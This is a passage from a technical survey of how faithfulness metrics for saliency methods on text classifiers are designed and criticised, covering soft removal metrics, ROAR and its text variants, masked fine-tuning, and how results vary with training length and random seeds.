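$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

For Soft-NC the program removes each token with probability $s_i$ instead of keeping it. Higher is better for both.

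In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a fault in this design. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so a method with a higher average score keeps more of the text, and the output stays closer to the original whether or not the scores pick out the right words. They measured the effect on film reviews with Llama, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. DeepLIFT, a relative of Integrated Gradients, kept 20 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.087, while random scores kept 80 words and got 0.132. The distortion is much harder to see in Soft-NC, where DeepLIFT got 0.006 and random scores got 0.005.

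Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For a text of four words, method A might give scores of 0.81, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and method B scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but A keeps 0.95 words on average and B keeps 1.5, so B has an advantage under the original metric. If the target is set to A's average score of 0.2375, $\alpha$ is 1 for A and 2 for B. Squaring B's scores gives A's, so both methods now get the same result.

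Bartička's argument that SmoothGrad suffers from flattening the scores fails for metrics based only on rankings, but flattening does affect soft metrics. It could improve a method's result on the original versions if it raised the average score, but it can worsen the result after the correction. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Both average 0.3, so neither needs adjusting if the target is 0.3, but the top word is kept 90% of the time with the first method and only 60% with the second. If that word decides the label, the flatter method gets a worse result although its ranking is just as good. Rescaling all scores to run from 0 to 1 beforehand would undo this kind of flattening, so a study also has to report its rescaling step.

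Huang and Chan compared nine methods, not including SmoothGrad, on Llama and on Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter open model. They varied $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the area under the resulting curve. The table gives averages over three classification and two text-generation datasets. Value Zeroing sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention.

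| Method | Soft-NS, Llama | Soft-NC, Llama | Soft-NS, Mistral | Soft-NC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

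When the number of kept words is controlled, every method beats random scores on Soft-NS, as it should. But on Soft-NC, random scores beat the gradient and gradient times input on Mistral, and on SST-2 alone they beat all eight real methods.

Grad-ELLM ranks first on Llama because of BoolQ, where it scored 2.40. A score above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the output more than blanking the whole input did, which is hard to interpret as a sign of a good explanation. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing leads with 0.568 and Grad-ELLM has 0.550. Huang and Chan also used these same metrics to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model.

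Huang and Chan also found that the methods outperformed random scores mainly when the target was above 0.5, so that more than half of the words were affected. A method that had found the few decisive words should do best when it can keep only a few. Either the models need a lot of context or the methods rank the wrong words highest, and Huang and Chan could not tell which.

### Ten metrics applied to the same explanations

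*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) scored nine methods on ten metrics, using film reviews, news articles and two kinds of classifier. These tests also omit SmoothGrad. The results for a transformer trained on film reviews show how much the ranking of methods can change from one metric to another. Deletion removes the top-scored words first and records the probability the classifier still gives its prediction. Insertion adds those words first to an empty text. Monotonicity and infidelity correlate the scores with changes in the output. The table gives each method's rank, and tied methods share a rank.

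| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Monotonicity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Gradient SHAP | 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Feature Ablation | 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Gradient | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT | 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| LIME | 8 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| KernelSHAP | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

KernelSHAP ranks last on deletion and first on insertion and monotonicity. These ranks exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because insertion scores range only from 0.760 to 0.819, while deletion scores range from 0.189 to 0.655. On monotonicity, however, KernelSHAP scored 0.979 and the next-best method only 0.203.

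That figure is suspicious. Guo and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with ten altered copies per text, and these reviews had up to 200 tokens. Bartička's experiment on Czech news showed that KernelSHAP finds little when it has fewer copies than tokens. Its poor deletion score is therefore probably due to a bad setting, and its near-perfect monotonicity score probably comes from how the metric works rather than how well KernelSHAP explains the classifier. A row of random scores would have settled the matter, but there is none.

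Guo and colleagues summarise the ten metrics by averaging each method's ranks, which gives some measurements extra weight. Region perturbation averages the fall in probability as the top words are removed, and deletion averages the probability that remains. The two add up to between 0.93 and 0.95 for every method in the table, so they contain the same information, and a third metric expresses that information as a ratio. The average therefore counts a good result on deletion three times.

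DeepFaith, a neural network trained to produce saliency scores, had the best average rank, which is not surprising because Guo and colleagues had trained it on explanations filtered using all ten metrics. They also prove that one explanation can be optimal on all ten if its scores order every set of words by the effect of removing that set. Such scores don't always exist. Call the features in Edin and colleagues' third model a and b (the first pair) and c and d (the second). Removing c and d has more effect than removing a and c, so d must score higher than a. But removing a and b has more effect than removing b and d, so a must also score higher than d, which is impossible.

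The news results also call for caution. For both classifiers, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient have identical scores to three decimals on at least eight of the ten metrics. Two methods with different formulas are unlikely to agree this closely by chance, so the code may have computed the same thing twice.

### Models that answer without reading the text

Removal metrics assume that the prediction depends on the text. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption fails for large language models, which may answer from what they learned in training rather than from the text. They cite earlier findings that such models still predict a sentiment after every emotional word has been removed, and answer questions whose text lacks the information needed. Removing words can also cause a model to refuse to answer,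 which a metric would record as a large change in the prediction. And because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, some changes are not caused by the missing words.

They study the explanations that language models write about their own answers, but the argument applies equally to saliency scores because the test is the same. One reply is that if a prediction stays the same after its supposed evidence is removed, the explanation was wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this reading. If the model ignored the text, any method that distributes importance among its words is misleading, and a comprehensiveness of zero is the correct result. But that result can't help anyone choose between methods, because all of them will score about the same, as they did when Kamp and colleagues trained classifiers on random labels.

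In Huang and Chan's results for Llama, removing an average of 80 words at random from a film review moved the output only 0.5% as far as blanking the entire review did. The model may have ignored the reviews, or the remaining words may have been enough, since a long review usually repeats its verdict. Giving the model the instructions without a review would help to separate these explanations. If it still names the same class with the same confidence, the words in the review did not decide the answer.

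## Training the model so that removal is a fair test

When a word is removed, a classifier trained only on complete texts may change its prediction because of the gap itself rather than the loss of the word. If the training data also includes texts with gaps, the classifier can learn that a gap is not evidence for any class, and a fall in accuracy then measures lost information. Researchers either train a new model after each removal or train one model to handle missing words from the start.

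### ROAR and the image results for SmoothGrad

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced retraining for images and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-scored 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
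4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels for comparison.

A good method makes accuracy fall further than random removal does.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.5%, so most of the fall came from the images looking unfamiliar.

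The table gives accuracy on photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and dishes (Food-101), where networks scored 66.7% and 84.5% on intact images. Every column is for images with a tenth of their pixels left. The removal columns leave the lowest-ranked tenth, so lower accuracy is better, and the "kept" columns leave the highest-ranked tenth, so higher accuracy is better.

| Ranking by | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Food-101, top 90% removed | Food-101, top 10% kept |
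|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 38.1 | 37.2 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 57.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 64.6 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 55.3 | 8.3 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 55.0 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

SmoothGrad scores very poorly in the removal columns. Networks could still recognise birds almost perfectly well without the 90% of pixels it ranked highest. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random removal. Hooker and colleagues concluded that plain SmoothGrad is no better than a single gradient map and sometimes worse, although it needs 15 times as many gradients.

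The "kept" columns suggest that the sign of the scores caused much of this. SmoothGrad's highest-ranked tenth was about as useful to a network as its lowest-ranked tenth (64.6% and 65.0% on Birdsnap), and both were much more useful than a random tenth. We would expect this from signed scores, because pixels with strongly negative gradients rank at the bottom, so ROAR leaves them in the image even though the output is just as sensitive to them as to the pixels at the top. Squaring a single gradient map, which removes the sign, also turned it from worse than random to slightly better. The results table has no row for SmoothGrad's average with the sign removed, so we can't tell how much of its failure the sign explains.

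Another possible cause, according to *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), is that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If the pattern of gaps differs between classes, accuracy stays high even when the removed pixels were important.

### What carries over to text

The image results are evidence against text versions of SmoothGrad that keep the sign. They are much weaker evidence against versions that use the length of the gradient, because those versions cannot rank a token with a strong gradient last. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* averages lengths, so opposing gradients cannot cancel. They cannot cancel in SmoothGrad-Squared either, which makes the paper's version closer to that method than to the one that failed on images.

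Text is also redundant in a different way from images. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that a network can do well with a random tenth of them. A tenth of a 20-token sentence is two tokens, and if "not" is missing, the words next to it do not replace it. But long documents often repeat their evidence, which can make a good saliency method look bad.

### Recomputing the scores after each removal

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They replaced words with a mask token, which keeps the text the same length, and masked another 10% in each round. They recomputed the saliency scores with the newly trained model before each round, and called the result Recursive ROAR.

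A toy case shows why this is necessary. Suppose every text has ten words. Each positive text contains "superb" and "delightful", each negative text contains "dreadful" and "tedious", and the other eight words are uninformative. Either word in a pair is enough to identify the label, but the classifier uses only "superb" and "dreadful". A faithful method gives the word the classifier uses the top score and the other nine words zero, so those nine are ranked at random. The table shows the accuracy of a retrained classifier.

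| Words masked | Random order | Scores computed once | Scores recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 99% | 94% | 50% |
| 5 | 89% | 78% | 50% |
| 8 | 69% | 61% | 50% |

When the scores are computed only once, "delightful" can rank anywhere below first, and a retrained classifier can use it until it is masked. Recomputing the scores each round prevents this. The classifier retrained without "superb" has to use "delightful", so the faithful method ranks that word first and the next round masks it.

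Madsen and colleagues summarise such curves in one number, the relative area between curves (RACU). Let $b(r)$ be the accuracy after masking a random share $r$ of the words, and $p(r)$ the accuracy after masking the top-scored share. Then

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big[b(r) - p(r)\big]\, dr}{\int_0^1 \big[b(r) - b(1)\big]\, dr}$$

Random scores get 0%, and a method would get 100% if its first removal destroyed all the information. In the toy case, the faithful method gets 20% with fixed scores and 78% with recomputed ones. If the eight uninformative words had tiny positive scores instead of zero, "delightful" would always come last and the fixed scores would get −39%, so a faithful method could look much worse than chance.

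On real data, a set of long hospital records for diagnosing diabetes, the gradient and gradient times input also beat random removal only when Madsen and colleagues recomputed the scores. Removing 10% at a time may still be too coarse. On one set of artificial stories, masking about 30 tokens in one round left RoBERTa with 65% accuracy, while masking ten tokens one by one reduced it to 30%.

### How far the ranking depends on the task

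Madsen and colleagues trained RoBERTa and an LSTM with an attention layer five times each on eight datasets. SST and IMDB contain film reviews, SNLI contains pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, and Anemia and Diabetes contain hospital records. The three bAbI sets contain artificial stories with questions that need one, two or three sentences to answer. The table gives RACU in per cent. "Gradient" means the length of the gradient vector, and Integrated Gradients (IG) uses a baseline of zeros.

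| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, gradient times input | LSTM, IG | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, gradient times input | RoBERTa, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
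| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No method is best on every dataset. On RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients leads on the film reviews and SNLI but comes last on all three bAbI sets, so testing on only the film reviews or only bAbI would have led to opposite recommendations. Integrated Gradients also takes longer to compute than the gradient. For RoBERTa on IMDB, Madsen and colleagues list 2 hours 10 minutes for Integrated Gradients and 10 minutes for the gradient.

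Whether gradient length or gradient times input does better hardly depends on the task. On RoBERTa, gradient length does better on all eight datasets, although the margins on Anemia and bAbI-3 are smaller than the uncertainty. On the LSTM, gradient times input does much better on both sets of film reviews. Bastings and colleagues found the same contrast between BERT and LSTMs in a very different test, which used planted shortcuts.

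Some of the low scores may come from leaked labels rather than a bad method. Madsen and colleagues compute saliency for the correct label, so the choice of masked words can reveal that label. Their example is the word "and", which might be slightly more common in positive reviews. If a method masks "and" in positive reviews only, every remaining "and" marks a negative review, and the retrained model becomes more accurate. RoBERTa's accuracy on bAbI-3 rose slightly at one point as more words were masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that the leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

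### A retrained model is a different model

The saliency scores describe the original classifier, but ROAR measures the accuracy of classifiers retrained after words are removed. Hooker and colleagues answer that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. The toy case shows how this inference can fail. Suppose an unfaithful method ranks "delightful" first, although the original classifier ignores it, and ranks "superb" first once "delightful" is gone. Accuracy falls to 50% after two words, as it does with the faithful method, so both methods score 78%. Retraining measures whether the removed words contain information that no other word can replace, which depends more on the data than on any one classifier. Madsen and colleagues accept that Recursive ROAR evaluates an architecture rather than a particular trained model.

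Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) therefore leaves out ImageNet and reports ROAR only on CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, reduce both the computation and the label leak by fine-tuning a single extra model on randomly masked inputs. Because the training masks don't depend on any saliency method, they cannot teach the model to infer the label from what is missing. The test then removes no more of an input than training did. If training masked up to 10% of a 100-token text and a method highlights 40 tokens, the test removes at most 10 of those 40, chosen at random. To check the metric, they added increasing amounts of random error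 to a saliency method, which gave them versions whose correct order they knew in advance. The metric recovered that order better than earlier metrics did on images, time series and text. However, the fine-tuned model is still not the original classifier.

### One model that accepts masks from the start

The objection disappears if the classifier people use has itself been trained to handle masks. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the need for this with a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in the classifier's training data, so the prediction depends on BERT's pretraining and on chance. Every removal score for this classifier compares the original prediction with that one.

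The proposed remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of each text to the training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with randomly removed words by up to 22.9 points. The table compares comprehensiveness, in percentage points, on ordinary BERT classifiers and on classifiers trained this way.

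| Dataset | LIME, ordinary | LIME, trained with gaps | IG, ordinary | IG, trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 15.5 | 11.8 |

LIME stays ahead of Integrated Gradients on every dataset when the classifiers are trained with gaps, but its lead shrinks by 31% to 48%. Part of its advantage on ordinary classifiers therefore seems to have come from finding gaps that those classifiers react to oddly. Random search also benefits from these reactions. The best of many random sets of words had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 on the ordinary BoolQ classifier and 31.6 on the one trained with gaps.

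Hase and colleagues left the plain gradient out of their main table because it did much worse than the other methods. They had scored each token by summing the entries of its gradient, which on BERT can leave nothing but rounding error. Training the model on inputs with tokens removed cannot fix a poor way of turning the gradient into a score.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) extended the idea to any amount of masking. Its masked fine-tuning leaves half of each training batch intact and masks a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each text of the other half. Across 16 datasets, RoBERTa classifiers trained this way lost no accuracy on complete texts, but needed about twice as many passes through the data. The larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on the artificial bAbI stories.

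They also tested whether masked texts had become familiar to the classifiers. On fully masked texts, ordinary classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class, while those given masked fine-tuning did at least as well. They then used a statistical test to compare the models' internal representations of masked test texts with those of randomly masked validation texts. The two matched consistently only after masked fine-tuning, though a match does not prove that the inputs are familiar, since the test can only detect unfamiliar ones.

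Madsen and colleagues could run the recursive test without retraining because one model handled all amounts of masking. The table shows RACU on SST-2 alongside the earlier Recursive ROAR results, where these exist.

| Method | Masked fine-tuning | Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 40.4 | 26.1 |
| Gradient times input, absolute | 23.5 | 18.6 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2 | – |
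| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 32.9 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 105.6 | – |
| Occlusion, absolute | 54.9 | – |
| Occlusion, signed | 171.3 | – |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – |

The three methods with results in both columns keep their order, but not on bAbI-2, where Integrated Gradients moves from last place to first, though only by two points. Values above 100% are possible because a signed method can remove all the praise from a mixed review and leave the criticism, which pushes the classifier to the wrong answer rather than to a guess. The negative value for signed gradient times input fits the earlier explanation that normalisation in BERT-type models makes this score's sign unreliable.

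Occlusion and beam search mask words themselves, and masked fine-tuning doesn't remove the advantage that this gives them on a removal test.

Another limitation is that masked fine-tuning changes the classifier. In the toy case, an ordinary classifier can ignore "delightful", but one that is often trained on texts without "superb" has to learn both words. The test is then fair for the new classifier but gives little information about an ordinary one. Developers have to choose masked fine-tuning before they train, so it can't help with a classifier already in use.

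### Faithfulness relative to what the model was trained on

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this requirement into the definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a set of interventions, such as replacing tokens with masks, and a tolerance $\xi$. Saliency scores are faithful if they meet two conditions. *Agreement* means that the scores predict the effect of each intervention on the logit to within the tolerance:

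$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ the change that the scores predict. *Validity* means that the model's training covered those interventions. A gradient can fail on agreement, because it describes tiny changes and the user wants to know about removal. Occlusion on an ordinary classifier fails on validity.

The definition settles the dispute over retraining, since the model that people test is the one they use, but good scores can still be hard to find. Suppose a classifier has learned both "superb" and "delightful" through masked training. Masking either word alone barely changes its output, so occlusion gives both a score near zero. Adding the two scores predicts almost no change when both words are masked, but the classifier is then reduced to guessing, so the scores fail on agreement even though the interventions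 are valid.

A stronger objection is that the definition rules out too much. Most existing classifiers were not trained on masked text for their task, so no scores for them could count as faithful with respect to masking, however accurately they predicted its effects. Hase and colleagues point out that, for a single trained model, replacing the words is clearly what lowered its confidence. A developer who expects damaged or truncated texts may want to know how the classifier reacts to them.

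Madsen and colleagues applied the definition to Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained from the start to restore masked tokens. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling-8B also routes its predictions through concepts that people can understand, so the comparison doesn't show how much masking alone affects performance.

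The text experiments with Recursive ROAR, Counterfactual Training and masked fine-tuning did not include SmoothGrad. Adding it to the last of these would take little extra compute, because a single trained classifier can serve for every method. But masked fine-tuning trains the classifier on masks, not on the noisy embeddings at which SmoothGrad computes its gradients. Meeting the validity condition for noise as well would require training on noisy embeddings. This would probably make the classifier resemble its own smoothed copy, so SmoothGrad's scores would differ less from those of the plain gradient.

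## When the trained model is the cause

Two classifiers can assign the same label to nearly every text and still have very different gradients. A gradient-based method may then score well on one and badly on the other, even with the same settings, texts and reference answer. Differences in training length, random starting weights or extra terms in the training objective can all cause this.

### Training for too long

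Bartička's English classifiers overfitted, meaning they kept improving on the training sentences while getting worse on new ones. To measure the effect on saliency scores, Bartička fine-tuned BERT-base for one to five epochs (passes through the training data) and computed the top-1 overlap with the word ratings each time. The table shows the results with 500 altered copies for KernelSHAP, 100 copies for SmoothGrad and 100 steps for Integrated Gradients. The last column gives the standard deviation across the five trained instances in the main experiment.

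| Method | 1 epoch | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad times input | 0.409 | 0.360 | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.321 | 0.010 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.307 | 0.314 | 0.258 | 0.242 | 0.018 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.413 | 0.408 | 0.401 | 0.400 | 0.406 | 0.011 |
| Gradient times input | 0.135 | 0.122 | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.097 | 0.013 |
| Gradient, signed mean | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.145 | 0.006 |

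After one epoch of training, SmoothGrad times input and KernelSHAP performed almost equally. After five, KernelSHAP performed much better, so a comparison of the two methods depends on when training stopped.

The thesis gives one number for each training length. If each comes from a single model, chance alone would typically make two models differ by about 0.014 for SmoothGrad times input (0.010 times $\sqrt{2}$) and 0.025 for Integrated Gradients. The falls of 0.088 and 0.098 are about six and four times as large, so they are very probably real. KernelSHAP's fall of 0.007 could easily be chance. The signed mean of the gradient hardly changed, but on BERT it is mostly rounding error, so its score had little room to fall.

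Bartička's explanation is that an overfitted model behaves sensibly at its training examples and erratically between them. Integrated Gradients uses gradients at artificial points between the baseline and the input, where the gradients may oscillate. SmoothGrad is less affected because its noisy copies stay closer to the real sentence, and KernelSHAP uses no gradients.

The results for Integrated Gradients support this. Going from 50 to 100 steps raised its overlap by 0.002 after one epoch and by 0.026 after five. Extra steps only make the average along the path more precise, so their growing benefit suggests that the gradients on the path had become more uneven. Extra copies in SmoothGrad times input should also help more when gradients are more erratic, but going from 20 to 100 copies raised its overlap by 0.042 after one epoch and by only 0.020 after five.

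Overconfidence might also contribute. The thesis took gradients of the probability, which contain the factor $p(1-p)$, and overfitted classifiers tend to give probabilities near 0 or 1. If the typical logit rises from 3 to 6, the weight of a noisy copy with a probability of 0.5 rises from about 5.5 times that of a typical copy to about 100 times. Integrated Gradients would then get most of its score from the short stretch of the path where the probability climbs, and would need more steps to cover it. Repeating the runs with gradients of the logit would remove this factor. If the overlap recovered, the use of probability gradients would be partly responsible, along with the training.

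The model may instead have started to rely on other words. A classifier that trains for too long can memorise details of its training reviews, such as actors' names, and a faithful method that found them would score worse against the fixed word ratings. KernelSHAP's results are evidence against this explanation. It measures what happens when words are removed, so its overlap should also have fallen if different words had come to matter, but it stayed flat with 100, 200 and 500 copies. This isn't conclusive, since two models can have the same average overlap while relying on different words in individual sentences.

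Comparing KernelSHAP's rankings for the one-epoch and five-epoch models sentence by sentence would help to show whether the model came to rely on different words or the gradient-based scores became worse. If the same words ranked highest for both models, the model would still be relying on them and the scores would have become worse. A planted shortcut would be a cleaner test, because the planted token decides the label however long training lasts. Once a check had confirmed that each model used the token, a fall in precision could not come from a change in the evidence the models use.

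A classifier's gradients can deteriorate while its predictions stay much the same, because predictions put few constraints on gradients. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) altered the gradients of a BERT sentiment classifier while leaving 99% of its predictions unchanged. Its gradient and SmoothGrad scores changed almost completely, while its Integrated Gradients scores changed much less. But with Bartička's overfitted models, Integrated Gradients deteriorated slightly more than SmoothGrad times input, so a method can withstand one kind of distortion and not another.

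If erratic gradients cause poor scores, training that smooths them should help. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) penalised large gradients and trained their classifiers to give stable answers under small changes to the input. Faithfulness scores improved for five saliency methods on six datasets. The training also pushed the model's attention to match its saliency scores, so smoothing may explain only part of the improvement.

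### Two trainings of the same classifier

Fine-tuning usually adds new layers to a pretrained model, and a number called the seed determines the random starting weights in those layers. Zafar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in those weights. They used BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each, on financial news, SST-2, IMDB and short biographies labelled by profession. The two classifiers in a pair made the same prediction for 88% to 98% of the texts.

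For texts on which both classifiers agreed, the team took the top-scored quarter of the tokens from each classifier. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets would overlap by about 14%. In a 20-token sentence, classifiers that share four of their five top tokens have an overlap of 67%. The team also compared each trained classifier with an "untrained" one, which had random weights in the top layers. The table shows the average percentage overlap over the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

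| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad length | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients, length | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

These averages don't show how much the top tokens can differ between models on a single sentence. One sentence in SST-2 praises a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", and both BERT classifiers labelled it positive. The plain gradient's top six tokens included "substance", "rather" and "coloring" for one classifier, and "heart", "suspense" and both pieces of "deftly" for the other. Only "at" and "yarn" were in both sets.

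Zafar and colleagues conclude that the methods can fail both tests. The overlap with the untrained classifier looks worse than it is, though, because they randomised only the top layers and kept the encoder, the large pretrained part underneath. Let $v$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the vector that the encoder passes up, and let $J_i$ be the matrix of rates at which this vector changes with token $i$'s embedding. By the chain rule, the token's gradient is $J_i^\top v$. If random top layers make the entries of $v$ independent, with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, then

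$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J_i^\top v \rVert^2 = s^2 \lVert J_i \rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert J_i \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J_i$. Tokens to which the encoder is most sensitive therefore tend to have the longest gradients, whatever the top layers compute. Gradient length partly describes the encoder, which the trained and untrained classifiers largely share.

KernelSHAP's lower overlap with the untrained classifier isn't clear evidence that it is more faithful either. Its scores normally have a sign, and random top layers scramble the signs, which may lower the overlap. The three gradient-based methods in the table use lengths, which have no sign.

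Zafar and colleagues expect two classifiers that make the same predictions to get the same scores, citing Sundararajan and colleagues' principle of implementation invariance. But that principle applies to models with identical outputs on every possible input, and two classifiers can agree on all ordinary reviews and still differ on other inputs. In the earlier toy case with two interchangeable words, one training run could produce a classifier that uses only "superb" and another a classifier that uses only "delightful". A faithful method should give these two classifiers different scores. Zafar and colleagues also suggest that such redundancy could explain part of the disagreement.

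Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested what happens when a text has no redundant evidence. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with 200 seeds on ten-word sentences that contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other, and kept 100 equally accurate models. They scored tokens with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the tokens. When the name was the only evidence, the scores from different seeds were almost perfectly correlated. So changing the seed doesn't necessarily change the scores, at least with this method, and much of the disagreement on ordinary texts may come from models using different evidence.

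The team then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. For that class, the correlation between each model's scores and the other models' average scores fell to about 0.7, which is still high for texts in which no word is evidence for the class. The highest average scores seemed to fall on words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Scores from models trained with different seeds can therefore agree because the models share a bias.

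On real texts, scores varied less between seeds for models that separated astrophysics from number theory abstracts than for models that separated French news from opinion articles. Loncour and colleagues think this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, though the two datasets also differed in text length and language. In earlier work on the French articles, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues recommended reporting how explanations vary over many seeds instead of explaining a single model (*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, 2024). A simpler classifier based on linguistic features gave the same explanation every time but was less accurate.

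Kamp and colleagues found something similar with six methods. They measured the distance between seeds in where the top token fell. The average was 0.26 for BERT classifiers trained on random labels, compared with at most 0.15 on real sentences about causes and effects. Part of this gap is because they compared 20 token positions in the random texts and only three sentence positions in the real ones.

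SmoothGrad's noise is random too, and Zafar and colleagues averaged only ten copies, so some of the disagreement between their classifiers may come from the noise rather than the training. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) shows how to separate the two. It varied the model's seed and the explanation method's seed in turn, using networks that analysed students' activity in online courses. Importance scores varied a great deal with the model's seed and much less with the method's. The same design could be applied to text by running SmoothGrad twice on one classifier and once on a second.

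### Scores from a network with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. If the saliency scores stay the same, they can't describe what the network learned. On photographs, the gradient maps changed as they should, but the maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomised many layers.

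The outline comes from the multiplication. For a pixel with value $x_j$ and a random gradient $g_j$, the expected size of the product is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|x_j g_j| = |x_j|\; \mathbb{E}\,|g_j|$$

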